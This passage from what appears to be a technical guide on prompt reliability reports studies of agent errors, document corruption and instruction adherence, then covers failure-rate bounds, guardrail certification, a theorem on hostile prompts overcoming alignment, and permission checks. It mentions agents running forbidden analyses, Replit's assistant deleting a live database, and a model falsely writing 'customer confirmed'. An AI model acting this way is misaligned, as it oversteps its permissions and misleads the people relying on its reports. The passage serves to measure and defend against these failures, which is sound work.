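Agents made many of the errors after correctly reporting the relevant measurement. Of the 272 cases where an agent had reported it correctly and should not have continued, it took the wrong route in 201. The scoring was strict, because running a forbidden analysis counted as an error even if the agent disregarded the result. Experts who read a sample of the final reports estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence in 47% of such cases (interval 31% to 61%).

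The standard prompt did not mention that stopping could count as completing the task, so Peng and colleagues added explicit permission to stop. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions for some of the models. Its last two columns cover all decisions to continue, including unpaired ones.

| Model | Should stop or divert: standard | With permission | Should continue: standard | With permission |
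|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17 | 25 | 78 | 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 27 | 82 | 81 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 29 | 82 | 83 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 13 | 27 | 77 | 80 |

With the added permission, the model with the highest overall score went from 23% to 79% correct when it should have stopped or diverted, but from 82% to 67% correct when it should have continued. The other 12 models all remained below 50% on stopping. The effect of the permission ranged from nothing to 56 points depending on the model, so a developer would have to test it on both kinds of case.

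### Damage to delegated documents

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how repeated editing by a model changes a document. They tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, cookery and music. Each edit came with an instruction to reverse it. In one case, the model split an organisation's accounts into a file for each type of expense, then merged the files back in date order.

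A perfect editor would recover the original, so the researchers could measure damage without writing correct answers. Software compared the content of the two versions. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg did not lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowered it a lot.

After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, the average score was 80.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.5% for GPT-5.4. Each edit took place in a new session, so drift within a conversation cannot explain the losses. Errors persisted because each edit started from the document the previous one had produced.

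A few large errors caused most of the drop in score. Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least ten points. Such failures caused 81% to 97% of the total loss, depending on the model. The table shows the percentage of runs with at least one critical failure.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5 | 26.6 | 38.1 |
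| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7 | 40.4 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9 | 42.5 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.3 | 69.2 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o | 77.2 | 95.4 | 96.4 |

Stronger models were no better at avoiding small errors. Their advantage was that critical failures came later and in fewer round trips.

Rare large errors are harder to detect early than gradual loss, even when the average loss is the same. If a model lost 2.8% of a document's remaining content in every round trip, each document would retain about 75% after ten. The average would also be 75% if half the documents stayed perfect and the other half each lost half their content in a single edit. An early check would reveal some of the gradual loss and give a fair idea of what was coming, but it usually finds nothing when errors are rare and large. After two edits, 86% of GPT-5.4's runs had no critical failure, yet most had one by the end. Comparing the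 document before and after every edit would catch more of these errors, and restoring the previous version would undo them.

The risk also seems to depend on the document and the edit. 45% of GPT-5.4's runs avoided a critical failure throughout, but only 22% would have done so if every round trip had carried the same 13.9% risk as the first. Of the 19 models, 17 made no meaningful changes to Python code, whereas even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a final score of 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4% for documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9% for those of 10,000.

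The choice of model affected scores most. Final scores ranged from 10.0% for GPT-5 Nano to 80.9% for Gemini. The surrounding software had smaller effects. Removing irrelevant documents from the context raised GPT-5.4's score from 71.5% to 77.8%, while adding basic tools for editing files and running code lowered it to 68.3%, though a better set of tools might help. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while leading models mostly altered it, so counting the entries in a document would miss much of the damage leading models cause.

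### Instruction files for coding agents

Developers often give coding agents standing instructions in a project file, such as the CLAUDE.md file that Anthropic's Claude Code reads at the start of a session. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, used 1,650 sessions to test common advice on organising these files. The test rule required the agent to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". Agents never wrote this comment in sessions without the file.

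McMillan varied four features of the files. The table gives the percentage of functions that followed the rule with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Feature | Versions | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0, 65.2, 67.7, 64.0 |
| Position of the rule | Five places, from top to bottom | 67.7, 63.2, 64.0, 64.0, 61.8 |
| Number of files | One, two and four | 67.7, 68.2, 61.7 |
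| Contradictory rule in another file | Absent, present | 63.7, 64.1 |

None of these features had a statistically detectable effect. There is fairly strong evidence that length and the contradictory rule made little difference within the range tested. The study could not rule out effects of up to about six points for position and number of files.

Within a session, each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average. An agent that began at 70% compliance would be at about 57% ten functions later. The decline was steep when the agent built an analytics page, milder when it reorganised a sidebar, and absent on average when it added a login system. McMillan noticed the pattern while analysing the data and had not planned to test for it, so it needs independent confirmation.

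Agents typically first failed to follow the rule at the fourth function, and they still followed it in 55% of the functions after that first omission. Some agents may have given the rule too little weight from the start, while others may have followed it less as they wrote more code. The study does not separate these explanations.

On the three tasks that involved many functions, agents followed the rule in about 62% of functions. But the study's totals imply that at least 674 of the 690 sessions on those tasks, or about 98%, contained at least one omission.

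Compliance depended more on the task and the model than on how the files were organised. It was 71.3% for the analytics page and 45.1% for the sidebar, although both had a similar number of functions. With the same file and software, Sonnet 4.6 complied in 67.7% of functions and Opus 4.6 in 54.9%. Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, but it ran on a newer version of Claude Code with reasoning switched on by default, so either the model or the software could explain its higher score. McMillan did not vary the wording of the rule, so it is unknown whether different wording would have raised compliance.

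## Obtaining guarantees from proofs and from controls outside the prompt

A prompt that has passed every test may still fail on the next request. A developer who needs firmer assurance can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from test results, or have ordinary software reject unacceptable output. A theorem also limits what a prompt's wording alone can secure against a user who wants the model to misbehave.

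| Kind of assurance | What it secures | What it assumes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on the error rate | With a stated confidence, failures are no more common than a stated rate | Future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases, and the scoring is right | Which cases will fail, and what happens when the users, model or prompt change |
| Theorem on long prompts | Nothing for the developer, because it rules out some guarantees against hostile users | The model is a mixture of a good and a bad component that always stay distinguishable | Whether real models fit this description, and how often anyone would write such a prompt |
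| Constrained decoding | Every completed output fits a grammar | The software applies the grammar correctly at every token | Whether the content is right, and whether the output is completed |
| Permission check | A forbidden action does not happen | Every route to the action passes through the check, which relies on trustworthy facts | Whether the permitted actions and the replies are right |

### Calculating a bound from test results

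Suppose a developer tests a prompt on 300 independent cases, drawn at random from the kind of requests it will receive, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.99% and lower for any higher p. The developer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. For n trials without a failure, this upper limit is approximately 3/n.

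A 95% confidence level means that, among many developers who used this method, no more than 5% would calculate a limit below their prompt's true failure rate. The limit also depends on how well the scoring detects failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly it looked for harm. If a developer's check detects only half of all failures, 300 results with no detected failures put the upper limit on the true rate at about 2% rather than 1%.

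When some cases fail, the developer can use the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. This limit is the highest rate at which there would still be a 5% chance of seeing that few failures or fewer. For three failures in 300 cases, it is about 2.6%.

Testing several prompts on the same cases and keeping the best one brings back selection bias. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of prompts. With 20 prompts, each limit needs 99.75% confidence, so 300 results without a failure give an upper limit of 2.0% on the failure rate.

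### Choosing a prompt with a guarantee

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill et al., 2023) uses such bounds to choose prompts. The developer sets a maximum risk α and a permitted probability of error δ. The procedure calculates an upper bound on the risk R(p) of each candidate prompt p and returns the prompts whose bounds are below α. With probability at least 1 − δ, R(p) ≤ α for every prompt it returns. R can measure how bad the replies are on average, how bad the worst ones are, or how unevenly bad replies are distributed among users.

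In one experiment, Zollo and colleagues compared 20 system prompts for a chatbot on 3,500 queries. They required, with 95% confidence, that at least 92.5% of replies have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less. The prompt with the best average helpfulness score failed this requirement on new data, while the most helpful of the approved prompts met it. The guarantee still allowed up to 7.5% of replies to be more toxic, and it did not apply to any individual user. The procedure may also approve none of the prompts.

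Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* to choose prompts for a guardrail, a model that decides whether to block a message. They certified a prompt only if they had 90% confidence that it would miss no more than a target share of attacks, set at 10%, 20% or 30%. On new data, every certified prompt stayed within its target. GEPA's prompts had no such target, and on one of the two sets of attacks on a model's instructions they missed 33% with one model and 40% with another.

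In 4 of 12 settings, none of the 20 prompts the team generated in advance qualified. A second method used the bounds to guide the writing of new prompts and found a qualifying prompt in all 12 settings. To keep the statistics valid, this method limits how much information the search receives about results on the held-out data.

A strict target can make a guardrail much less useful. On the same set of attacks, GPT-4o mini with the second method let through 86% of harmless messages at the 30% target but only 58% at the 10% target. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) also reports that strict targets are hard to certify. With one standard bound, 47 of 51 successes came from tasks with JSON output, and hardly any came from answering questions or classifying text.

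### Bounds without held-out data

A developer with few examples may want to use all of them in the search. PAC-Bayes bounds allow this by adding a penalty for prompts that seemed improbable beforehand. The developer first chooses a probability distribution P over possible prompts without looking at the examples, for instance the probabilities that a language model gives them. For a prompt q and m examples, a standard version of the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

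true error ≤ error on the examples + √[(log(1/P(q)) + log(m/δ)) / 2m].

In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) applied this idea to detecting hate speech with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The short prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a log probability of −17.4, and a much longer prompt that listed criteria had one of −83.3. With 200 examples and δ = 0.1, the formula above would add 0.25 to the first prompt's error and 0.48 to the second's.

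Madras and colleagues used a related formula to calculate an upper limit of 0.468 on the error rate of the short prompt, whose error on test data was 0.112. The long prompt, which a search had optimised for accuracy alone, had a limit of 1.63 and a test error of 0.141. A limit of 1.63 is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that even 0.468 is too high to be useful.

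Held-out data gives a much tighter limit. If the short prompt made 18 errors on 160 new examples, a rate close to its test error, the Clopper–Pearson limit at the same 90% confidence would be about 15%. For now, developers who can set aside even a modest number of examples should do so.

### When future cases differ from the test

All these bounds assume that the test cases and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Prompt Risk Control also assumes that the temperature and the model stay the same, so its bound may no longer hold after the provider updates the model.

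Zollo and colleagues developed a correction for a change in the queries. It needs a sample of the new queries but no scores for the replies to them. It assumes that the quality of replies to any given query has not changed. On a set of deliberately harmful queries, the median toxicity score was 0.00083. The uncorrected limit, 0.00078, was too low. The corrected limit, 0.015, was high enough but almost 19 times the actual score.

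In a conversation, the assumption can fail even if the users and the model stay the same, because the model's replies affect what users write next. Suppose a developer takes 300 logged conversations, has the model under a new prompt write the next reply in each, and finds no failures. The 1% limit then applies to conversations that the old prompt helped shape. If the new prompt leads the model to make an early mistake, users will object or become confused, and the conversation may become unlike any in the logs.

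Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, calculated how large this effect can become. They compared two policies, or ways of choosing replies, over H turns. Let εᵢ be the average difference between their reply probabilities at turn i, measured on conversations that one of them produced. If the score for a turn is at most r in size, their expected total scores differ by at most

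r × Σ (H − i) εᵢ, for i from 0 to H − 1.

If the difference is the same ε at every turn, this limit is 55rε for ten turns and 210rε for twenty, so doubling the number of turns nearly quadruples it. Wang and colleagues used the result to criticise training on fixed logs. It covers any two policies, so it should also apply to tests that compare two prompts for the same model. The real difference may be far smaller than the limit.

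Simulated users may accept mistakes that a person would reject, which introduces an error with a limit of the same form. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a way to measure rare harmful outputs, but it covers only single queries. Extending the method to conversations would require a model of how users respond.

A developer can avoid much of the problem by treating a whole conversation as one trial. If the new prompt handles 300 separate conversations with randomly chosen real users without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of such conversations will contain one. Turns within a conversation can depend on one another as long as the conversations are independent.

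Measuring each step's success rate separately cannot replace this test. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that two steps that each succeed half the time may both succeed in half of all attempts or in none.

### A limit on protection by wording

A bound for ordinary users does not cover someone who chooses messages to make the model misbehave. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, within their framework, if training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it, such a user can make it likely with a long enough prompt.

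They describe the model's distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, with α > 0.

Every sentence has a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. Whatever the prompt, the average score of the next sentence from P₋ is at most γ, a negative number. The components P₋ and P₊ must also remain distinguishable, meaning that as P₋ generates text, the logarithm of the ratio of each new sentence's probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊ averages more than β, a positive number.

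The theorem states that for any ε > 0, however small, some prompt lowers the average score of the model's next sentence to less than γ + ε. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

The proof relies on the way a prompt changes the weights of the two components. After a text s, the odds of P₋ against P₊ are

α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s).

Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence of the text multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. After seven sentences, P₋ has a weight of about 55%. Making the behaviour rarer helps only a little, because reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles log(1/α).

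A system prompt that encourages good behaviour does not remove the problem. Under some further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues showed that it increases the length of the hostile prompt needed to overcome it, roughly in proportion to the system prompt's own length. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies have a similar effect, so a hostile user has to write more in total. In an experiment with Llama 2 13B, the model's behaviour changed after about three sentences, and a system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The researchers could not separate a real model into components, so they used another model as a stand-in for P₋.

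The theorem's assumptions are stronger than they may appear. Any distribution can be written as a mixture of two others, but the theorem requires one component to behave badly after every possible prompt and always remain easy to distinguish from the other. A rare behaviour need not come from such a component. For example, if a model insults the user in one sentence out of 1,000, at random, whatever the earlier text, no prompt can make the insults more common. The theorem is therefore more relevant to consistent patterns of behaviour, such as a hostile persona, than to isolated errors. Wolf and colleagues leave open how well real models fit these assumptions.

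The theorem also doesn't show how often anyone would write such a prompt, so the failure rate among ordinary users could still be very low. It covers only the model itself, not software that restricts the length of a message or what the model can do.

### Restricting the form of the output

Softmax gives every token a positive probability, but the decoder does not have to choose among all of them. In constrained decoding, the developer supplies a grammar, which is a set of rules for the form of the output. Before each token, software works out which tokens could still lead to a complete output that follows these rules. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens. In the earlier customer-support example, excluding the token for denying a request would reduce its probability from 0.019 to zero and raise the probability of looking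 up the order from 0.637 to 0.649.

Every completed output fits the grammar, whatever the prompt contains, because an empty output can be extended into a valid one, each permitted token keeps a valid output possible, and the software allows the end marker only when the output is complete. The model may still reach its token limit before then, so the application has to treat unfinished output as a failure.

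When researchers asked for reasoning, many models spoiled their JSON by adding introductory sentences. Constrained decoding would prevent this, but a grammar that allows only JSON would also block the reasoning. A developer can let the model reason freely first and apply the grammar only to the final answer.

The content can still be wrong, since a refund of $400 fits the same grammar as the correct refund of $40. The restriction can even produce an answer to which the model gave a very low probability. Suppose a grammar allows only the labels "delivery: late" and "billing: duplicate". For a complaint about a broken parcel, the model starts with "delivery" half the time and, without the grammar, would then write "damaged" with probability 0.99 and "late" with probability 0.01. The grammar permits only "late" after "delivery", so it raises the probability of "delivery: late" from 0.5% to 50%.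 Adding a label for "other" would give the model a valid alternative, but would not guarantee that the model used it.

### Checking actions before they happen

A permission check is code that examines an agent's request to use a tool before other software carries it out. A refund tool can reject any request for more than $100 or for another customer's order, whatever explanation the model gives. Replit's assistant deleted a live database, which a database account without permission to delete anything could have prevented.

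The check has to cover every route to the action. Removing a "delete" tool is not enough if the agent can also run commands that delete files. The facts behind the decision must also come from a reliable source. If a purchase requires the customer's consent, the code should look for a recorded click on a confirmation button, because the model could write "customer confirmed" when the customer had not.

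Code can also enforce rules about an agent's work. A script could reject any change in which a function lacked the comment that McMillan's coding agents often left out. This would keep functions without the comment out of the project, but it would not check whether the functions worked.

A permitted action may still be a mistake, such as returning the wrong item from the right customer's order. A check on the refund tool also doesn't stop the model from promising a refund in its reply. The application would have to check the text as well to catch that, and many rules about text are too vague for ordinary code to enforce. A second language model can judge whether a reply makes an unauthorised promise, but it will sometimes be wrong, so the developer must again estimate an error rate.
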